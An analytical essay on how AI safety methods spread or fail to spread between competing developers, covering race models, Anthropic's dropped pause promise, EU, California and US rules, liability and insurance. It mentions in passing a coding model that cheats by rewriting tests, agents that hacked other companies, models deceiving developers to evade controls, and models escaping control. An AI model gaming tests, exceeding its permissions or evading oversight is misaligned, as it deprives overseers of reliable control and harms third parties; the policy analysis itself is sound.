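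A would have to know what C's model can do and how well C protects it. Companies find this hard to establish even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. C may exaggerate its model's abilities in public and keep some of its safeguards confidential, and either would make A more likely to lower its safeguards by mistake. The terrorist may also not realise that C's model would help, or may find it harder to use than A's. An attacker can also get more help from two models with different strengths than from either alone.

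The reasoning is weaker for accidents, because the people harmed haven't gone looking for the least careful model. If A's model starts giving bad medical advice, it harms A's customers whatever C's model does, and the harm grows with the number of customers.

This argument is weakest for loss of control. If one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is about 2%, and escaped systems might also help each other. In the three-developer example, A likewise adds to the total risk however dangerous C is, so C's refusal to adopt a fix for cheating gives A no good reason to drop the fix, except to save money or time.

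Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If five companies in turn each make a change that raises the total risk by 10%, the total is then 61% higher, though each company could truthfully call its own step small. A single careless release could also lead several companies to lower their safeguards at once. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the rival, but that still lets it come down almost to the rival's level. Safeguards that might have protected people independently would then depend on the least careful developer. Williams and colleagues found it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

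### The dropped promise to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the commitment in its earlier frameworks to stop training more capable models if the company could not make them safe enough. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with provisions for outside review. It also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps.

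Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It also expected that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

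Critics objected that the promise had been valuable only because it was supposed to hold under pressure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its word. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the change on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic replied that this was more than an impression, because employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

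The critics are right that a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. If a company drops the promise because competition has made it hard to keep, other companies and governments have less reason to rely on its next one. But Anthropic may also be right that a pause by one company would mostly let another company take the lead. That depends on how rivals respond, which economists have tried to model.

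### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders hoped that a careful company would change its rivals more than they changed it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market pressure to spread them. Other developers can adopt its published techniques, and its risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry.

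The company can also attract employees who care about safety. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that these companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This could influence OpenAI or Google, but probably has little effect on DeepSeek, which seldom competes with Anthropic for the same people.

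What rivals have copied partly supports the theory. OpenAI soon followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework, and other developers did too, though probably more because of government pressure. DeepSeek adopted Anthropic's work on written principles, but did so to improve its models' answers. No competitor is known to use inoculation prompting. A promise to pause was the hardest test of the theory, because a company that kept one could lose its lead. Several rivals also made such promises, but the Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that four of the five American developers it graded had weakened or dropped theirs.

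Amodei acknowledges a "real tension" in the strategy. A company has more influence when it is ahead, but being ahead speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to what rivals have visibly adopted than to Amodei's account of recruiting, though it doesn't make the theory false.

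### Whether safety research can backfire

A more pessimistic argument is that alignment research could put a more reckless developer in the lead. Suppose researchers show that advanced models need an additional safeguard, but no law requires it. Careful developers adopt it and slow down, while careless developers ignore it. More capable models attract more investment and do better research, so the careless developers gradually pull ahead and end up with the most powerful AI.

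With leads of only a few months, even a modest delay could change which developer is ahead. If a new generation of models takes six months and a safeguard adds 10% to that, a careful developer loses about 18 days per generation, or three months over five generations.

But much alignment research makes safeguards cheaper. Anthropic made its weapons classifiers far cheaper to run, which reduced the disadvantage of using them. Training on human feedback made products better, so the developers that used it gained customers. The argument applies best to research that discovers expensive new precautions without making them easier to take.

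The record so far also doesn't fit the prediction. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the best safety grades and the most capable models, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral have much worse grades and less capable models. Safety work may still be a disadvantage that richer companies can more easily afford, but it has not yet made a developer uncompetitive. The argument also holds only if evidence of danger won't persuade governments or careless managers to act, and the research is partly meant to produce such evidence.

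### Models of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model in which several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

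If the best team's lead in skill is *d*, and the teams know one another's skill, the best team can win with a safety level of:

*s* = *d* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

Here *e* measures hostility. It is 1 if a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and close to 0 if it hardly minds who wins. With a lead of 0.2 and full hostility, the winner adopts a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If hostility falls to 0.5 at the same lead, the chance of disaster falls to 60%, because the second team has less reason to take risks to overtake.

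More teams usually mean smaller leads. If each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average gap between the top two is 1/3 when there are two teams and 1/6 when there are five. Under full hostility, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that knowing more about one another's abilities can make teams take more risks.

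Under the model's assumptions, there is one winner and the losers' AI does no harm. A large lead therefore protects everyone, as optimists about a safe leader hope. It would not if C could still cause a catastrophe after losing.

#### How much a common rule could change

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which any developer can destroy the value of all the others. Three companies start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and try to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each spends 5% of its computing power on safety and divides the rest between capability research and customers. Danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Moving more slowly therefore gives a company time to learn, but it also delays its profits and reduces its chance of winning a commercial prize.

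A racing company will accept another month of delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger along the way, by at least:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is how much arriving early improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, a discount rate of 0.25%, a *κ* of 0.075 and a prize share of one half, the threshold is about 8.3% per month. If a common rule slowed all three together, none would lose ground to a rival, and they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

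| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Time to reach the final stage | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down and the others respond | 0.06% at one, 35% at the others | – | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

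The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model, which Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. The model's result is how much a common rule would change that scenario. The best rule would nearly stop capability research and be very hard to enforce, while a rule that allows only a year's delay would leave much more risk.

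The result also depends on the initial danger. If racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%. If the risk is below about 11.8%, companies never choose to spend half their computing power on research, however strong the contest. In surveys, AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though these don't assume such rapid progress. The companies in the model also ignore harm to everyone else, so their preferred common pace may still be too fast for society.

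In Gan's model, slowing down alone achieves 27% of what the common rule would. That supports Anthropic's case for coordination, but a lone pause still lowers the risk by 18 percentage points. The model leaves out part of Anthropic's argument, which is that a company that pauses could lose its influence over the others.

The backfire argument is only partly true in this model. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and nobody changes speed, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. But the companies respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, which brings the risk back up to 66% and cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Raising every company's safety spending from 5% to 25% also lowers the risk in an unrestricted race, to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule with the same safety spending.

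Gan found one other way to remove the incentive to race. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead by doing more research. But real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

#### When companies could pace themselves

Companies in both of these models choose a strategy only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can watch each other and change speed at any time. Their speeds range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum), and safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between the two. There is no danger while the more capable company stays within what safety knowledge can handle, but beyond that point both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

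Let *α* be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and *λ* the effective danger of racing. The possible outcomes for companies that start level at the edge of safety are:

| Danger | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| *λ* between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
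| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not racing at every stage |

*Pacing* here means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and the danger is a constant 0.3 whenever capability is ahead of safety. If *g* is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. The danger is below both, so the companies race. If *g* rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The danger is now above both, and pacing becomes the stable outcome. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because companies give up less growth by pacing.

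That is the opposite of what the backfire argument predicts, but the model doesn't refute the argument. Racing is more attractive when it is less dangerous, so research that reduces the danger of going beyond what is safe could encourage companies to do so. The effect of alignment research depends on whether it lets companies safely build more capable models or only makes unsafe progress seem less alarming.

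In the middle range, each company would prefer that both pace themselves, but will race if it expects the other to. They therefore need a way to check on each other. An agreement is harder to sustain if a company can hide its internal progress long enough to build a lasting lead before its rival notices. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models could shorten that delay. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information could increase risk because the teams in their model could not respond after seeing what others had done. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, so information makes a promise easier to enforce.

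The model has only two companies, and both know how dangerous racing is. It also assumes that alignment advances arrive on their own, that both companies receive and use each one at the same time, and that each one protects both equally. Even then, companies that start far beyond the edge of safety may race, because safety would take too long to catch up.

### An experiment with human players

People may not reason like the companies in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of online participants play companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after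 each further round. The player ahead at the end won a 100-point prize.

A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything they had earned in the game. The chance of this was the proportion of rounds in which they chose unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who chose unsafely in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

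Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely under the 90% maximum than under the 60% one, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player would choose unsafely. For a player who was level with a rival and had just played safe, seeing the rival play unsafe multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8 to 1.9, which would raise a 50% chance to roughly 65%.

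The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.34 in one statistical model (*p* = 0.048). In another model, which did not account for players' first moves, the figure was 1.27 and was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). After a player had chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, being further behind was associated with slightly lower odds of an unsafe choice. These results were exploratory, so a new experiment would have to confirm them.

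The participants were also not running companies, and their risks affected only their own winnings. An AI catastrophe could harm rivals and the public, which might make a developer more cautious, or the developer might ignore that harm. The experiment is modest evidence that people copy a rival's risky behaviour even when they could still play safe, which is roughly the behaviour that competitor-relative clauses permit.

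### What companies say they cannot do alone

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI progress. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They wanted technical and political tools for slowing down if AI began designing its successors faster than people could understand or control them, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

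The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept companies from slowing down on their own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Fudenberg and Koh's middle case is more hopeful, because a company would choose restraint if it could trust its rival to do the same. If the real situation is like that, reliable inspection could help a good deal even without heavy penalties.

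Companies also have an interest in saying that they can't slow down alone, since it excuses them from trying. The statement is better evidence than an excuse, because the signatories asked for tools that governments could use to restrain the signatories' own employers. But they gave up little by signing it, and it did not commit any company to a date or a limit.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was more specific about what a company could do by itself. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei thought that common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress would need coordination between companies in democratic countries. Some of that coordination would also need government support because of legal obstacles. A further step would be to try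 to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's.

He argued that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent them on alignment. Current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough to show researchers what can go wrong. But Anthropic had already acknowledged in June that a slowdown would be hard to enforce. According to the journalists Olson and Schechner, the company wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that a developer that continued while others paused could take the lead.

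## Rules, audits and liability that could compel adoption

Companies might accept a law requiring a proven alignment method more readily than a pause, because they could all keep training models. A would also lose fewer customers by using its method if B and C had to use it too. No government has passed such a law. Existing rules mostly require developers to publish a policy, test their models or report accidents, and B could do all of that without changing how it trains its coding model.

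### What Europe requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to compelling adoption. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the serious risks they find, guard the models against theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to meet these duties. Developers can choose not to sign it and show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

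The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must examine. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The chapter names misalignment as a possible cause. The other three risks are weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

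If B signs the Code, it has to test its model for these risks and decide whether they are acceptable, using criteria it sets and justifies itself. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or withhold the model, then assess the risks again. Qualified outsiders must usually test the model too. Before release, B sends the Commission's AI Office a report that describes every safeguard and its limitations.

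B might therefore need A's method to reduce its risks to an acceptable level, but it could also choose another remedy or argue that a model that rewrites tests poses no serious risk of loss of control. The Code gives examples of safeguards, such as filtering training data and monitoring model outputs, but requires none of them.

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Signing also gives outsiders limited information, because the Code requires signatories to publish only a summary of their safety framework, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

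Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

In the first test of these powers, the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic in October because their agents had hacked other companies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open as early as December. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the Commission could have little power over a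 model while its developer knows least about it. Neither case would settle whether a developer may leave out an alignment technique that it knows about.

### How one company's advance could become a duty

A rule requiring the "state of the art" could go much further. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that developers accept as the best available. The state of the art goes beyond best practice to the forefront of research, so A's method could qualify before any competitor had accepted it.

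If the law required state-of-the-art safeguards and developer A published its training method, developer B would have to show in its next report that it had used that method or an equally good one. If B later found a better method, A would have to match it. Safety would still depend on the least careful developer, but that developer's safeguards would improve as the leader's did, after a delay.

The Code only partly compels adoption. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate their models and estimate the risks, but their safeguards need only be "appropriate". An introductory clause adds that appropriate measures will "often" have to match the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A's test for cheating would therefore be more likely to spread than A's cure. That would still help, because signatories must also use state-of-the-art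 techniques to check whether their safeguards work, and a good test might show that a weak cure doesn't.

Someone would have to decide when a new method is well enough established to require. The two studies of SafeChain found different effects on reasoning, so a regulator that had made it compulsory after the first might have made some models worse. But if a regulator waits for several groups to confirm a result, developers may release another generation of models in the meantime.

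The duty would also change what companies publish. Suppose company A's method costs it $50 million a year but would cost company B $150 million, because B would have to build new training data. If publication obliges B to adopt the method, A gains a cost advantage of $100 million a year, which gives it a new reason to publish. But suppose A's researchers find a more effective method that costs $300 million a year, and A decides not to use it. Publishing that method could oblige A to use it too, so A would do better to keep it secret, or to stop funding research that might find such methods.

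A state-of-the-art duty would therefore encourage companies to publish methods they already find cheap and discourage them from publishing expensive ones, which may include the methods that matter most for catastrophic risks. A regulator could reduce this problem by giving a company that publishes a method extra time to adopt it, or by requiring only methods whose cost is reasonable for the danger they reduce. Samwald and colleagues suggest a gentler approach, in which a developer's innovation would merit "consideration for wider adoption" if the developer shows that it can achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

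Confidential reports avoid part of this problem, since developer A can describe an unpublished method to the AI Office without revealing it to competitors. But the office has to protect commercial secrets, so it could know that developer B's model cheats and that A has a fix, yet be unable to tell B what the fix is. It could still press B to explain why its results were so much worse than another developer's.

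### California and Congress

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

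The framework must describe how the company takes account of recognised standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A method that only A uses is not yet a consensus best practice, and a company can describe its approach to best practices without adopting a particular one. But if B writes in its framework that it trains every coding model with A's method, the law requires it to do so or to publish a changed framework with its reasons. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise B to promise very little. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties.

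Amodei, whose company supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, has argued that transparency is no longer enough. He wants the United States to regulate frontier models somewhat as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test large models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A good enough test would oblige B to fix the problem somehow, though such a law wouldn't name A's method either.

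The main proposal in Congress, the Great American AI Act, was still a discussion draft in June. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks and undergo audits by government-licensed organisations, and would bar states from regulating model development for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). By early December, Congress had passed neither the act nor Anthropic's proposal.

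### Promises in Washington and Paris

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor assesses it again, and an independent board committee oversees the whole process and makes sure problems are fixed.

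In December the companies agreed to dates, which Stan (2026) listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

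The auditors have no deadline. Companies also set their own minimum standards, so B could set a lower standard than A and pass an audit against it. An auditor might correctly report that B's monitoring was fully in order and that it caught the coding model cheating every week. B has promised to fix problems that its controls reveal, which could lead it to adopt A's method, but no outside body decides when a problem has been fixed.

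President Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legal duties. In Gan's model, it does not slow the race. The most useful provision for adoption may be the companies' agreement to meet regularly and set standards and best practices, which the planned Standards Authority could turn into a common test. Amodei called the accord "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks took it as evidence that the companies were already accepting responsibility, which suggests the administration was in no hurry to add a law.

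The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, does even less to compel adoption. The signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. If one developer reported a fault, another could learn that its own models might share it, but would not have to do anything about it.

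### An unused technique in court

A court might require more care than any of these documents do. Under American negligence law, an injured person can win damages by showing that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. A company can't always defend itself by showing that its competitors were just as careless.

In the classic case, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost barges in a storm off the American coast. Neither tug had a working radio that could receive weather forecasts, and tug owners did not generally supply one. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A developer that ignored a well-known fix for cheating by its models could be held liable on the same reasoning.

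In 1947 Hand gave a rough formula for deciding when a precaution is worth taking. Leaving it out is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

In the earlier example, company B declined a $1 billion technique because it counted only its own losses. Hand's formula includes everyone's losses, which makes the benefit about $50 billion a year, so B would be negligent. A's published paper would be strong evidence against B because it would show what the precaution was, roughly what it cost and when B could have known about it.

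B would have good arguments too. A method that works on A's models may do nothing for B's. The injured person would also have to show that the method would have prevented this injury, and most of the evidence would be in B's training records. Judges may be reluctant to second-guess engineers on a question that researchers disagree about.

The EU Code could help a court decide what a careful developer does. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations worldwide. An American court would not have to follow it, but a company that had signed it in Europe would find it awkward to argue in a California court that the same precautions were unreasonable.

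Fear of lawsuits can also discourage companies from testing safeguards. If B tests A's method, records that it works and then rejects it to save a month, those records could be disastrous in court, whereas never testing the method leaves less evidence. A rule that required developers to evaluate well-known safeguards and keep the results would remove this advantage of not testing. The EU Code similarly requires signatories to keep track of their main decisions about reducing risk and to justify their choice of method if they rely on it to comply.

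### When insurance makes a company more careful

Insurance can weaken the effect of liability, because a company that doesn't pay for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Insurers can counter it by charging careful companies less, inspecting companies' work and refusing to cover those that don't take basic precautions. Trout argues that insurance makes accidents less likely only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

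Suppose a technique costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 2% to 1% (these figures are invented). Suppose also that the company is liable for the whole loss if it can pay.

| Company's position | Its yearly gain from the technique | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay $2 billion, no insurance | $20 million | Adopt |
| Can pay $2 billion, insured for $1.5 billion at a fixed premium | $5 million | Decline |
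| Can pay $2 billion, insured for $1.5 billion at a premium that reflects its risk | $20 million | Adopt |
| Can pay only $200 million, no insurance | $2 million | Decline |
| Can pay only $200 million, must insure for $2 billion at a premium that reflects its risk | $20 million | Adopt |

At a fixed premium, insurance leaves a company that would otherwise have adopted the technique with too little incentive to do so, because it bears only $500 million of the loss. If the premium reflects the risk, adopting the technique lowers it by $15 million, which restores the incentive. Compulsory insurance has the largest effect on companies with few assets, which otherwise have little to lose.

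All this requires the insurer to know whether the technique works and whether the company uses it. Trout gives examples from other industries of insurers that charged too little to win customers, or helped customers avoid liability through superficial compliance and hiding information. AI risk is hard to price because there have been no catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and last year's safety record may be a poor guide to the safety of this year's model.

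Trout expects insurance to add less for ordinary product faults, since customers already punish unreliable products. He proposes requiring developers to insure only against the catastrophes that normal policies exclude. Ideally, the few leading developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer that covered them all. Each developer would then help to pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a financial reason to share its alignment methods with them and insist that they use them. Trout would not let a developer rely on an insurer that it owned alone, because the developer would still carry its own risk. He thinks a jointly owned insurer is unlikely to appear unless a government requires it.

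If a shared insurer misjudged an alignment method and required it for cover, every developer it insured would have the same hidden weakness. One accident could then be followed by several claims that the insurer didn't have the funds to pay.

### The three-point seat belt

In 1959 Volvo began fitting its cars with a three-point seat belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. Volvo let other carmakers use the patent for free.

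American carmakers still did not put the three-point belt in most of their cars. By 1964 they generally fitted lap belts in the front seats, after several states began to require belts, but a lap belt does not hold the chest. Shoulder belts stayed rare until a federal rule required them in the front seats of most new cars from January 1968. Many manufacturers then supplied a separate shoulder strap, which drivers could leave unfastened. The one-piece three-point belt became widespread only with the 1974 models, following another rule and about fifteen years after Volvo introduced it.

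Free access to the seat belt design was not enough to get it into cars. Even after carmakers fitted belts, only about 14% of American drivers wore them in 1983. That share rose quickly after New York in 1984 passed the first state law requiring people to wear them and other states followed.

Without a law, alignment methods are likely to spread less readily than seat belts did, because a safeguard against catastrophe mostly protects people who are not the developer's customers, while a seat belt protects the person who buys the car. Volvo could also support its case with its 1967 study of 28,000 accidents, but nobody can collect such figures for a disaster that has never happened.

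But a seat-belt law is much easier to write and enforce than a law requiring A's method. An inspector can see in a few seconds whether a car has a belt, and a belt that works in a Volvo will work in a Ford. A's method leaves no visible mark on B's model and may not suit it. Bohlin's design has changed very little since 1959, so a rule introduced nine years later still saved a great many lives. By the time a legislature had described A's method precisely enough to require it, developers might be training models quite differently. Rules about results, such as a test that every model must pass, would last longer than rules about particular techniques, provided the regulator can keep improving the test.

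### Developers and models outside the rules

These measures are least likely to reach C, the riskiest developer in the example. The White House accord covers six American companies. The Paris Call's signatories do not include the United States, China, Google or Meta. SB 53's main duties leave out companies with less revenue or smaller training runs, and California would have trouble enforcing them against a foreign company with no business there.

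The EU can reach further because its Act applies to any developer that offers a model in Europe, even for free. But a fine has little effect on a company with no European offices or bank accounts. The Commission could stop C from selling its model in Europe, but that wouldn't change how C trained it or who used it elsewhere. Liability has the same limits, because an injured person can collect damages only if a court has power over the company and the company has money to pay.

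The EU Code is difficult to satisfy for open-weight models, because it requires safeguards to withstand people retraining the model to remove them, and developers must take into account how they plan to release the model. On a strict reading, a developer could not release the weights of a very dangerous model unless its safeguards would survive retraining, and few existing techniques would. People who remove the safeguards do not usually take on a developer's duties, because the Commission generally treats them as new developers only if their changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

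The Code also has an exemption that resembles the companies' competitor-relative clauses. A signatory need not follow the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. This is reasonable as a rule about theft, since a thief could download the better model for free. But it also allows one developer's release to reduce the security required of others, although they must still have appropriate safeguards against misalignment.

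The rules are also uneven for models that a company uses only internally. The AI Act mainly covers models on the market and generally excludes purely internal uses that do not affect anyone else's rights. Signatories to the Code accept wider duties that cover development and their own use of a model. Companies that signed the White House accord have promised to monitor alignment during training, but the commitment is voluntary.

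California's law is clearer on this point. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and the company must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments. If B used A's method on the model it sells but not on the one that writes its research code, it would have to assess and report on the danger from the second model, but it would not have to use the method on that model.
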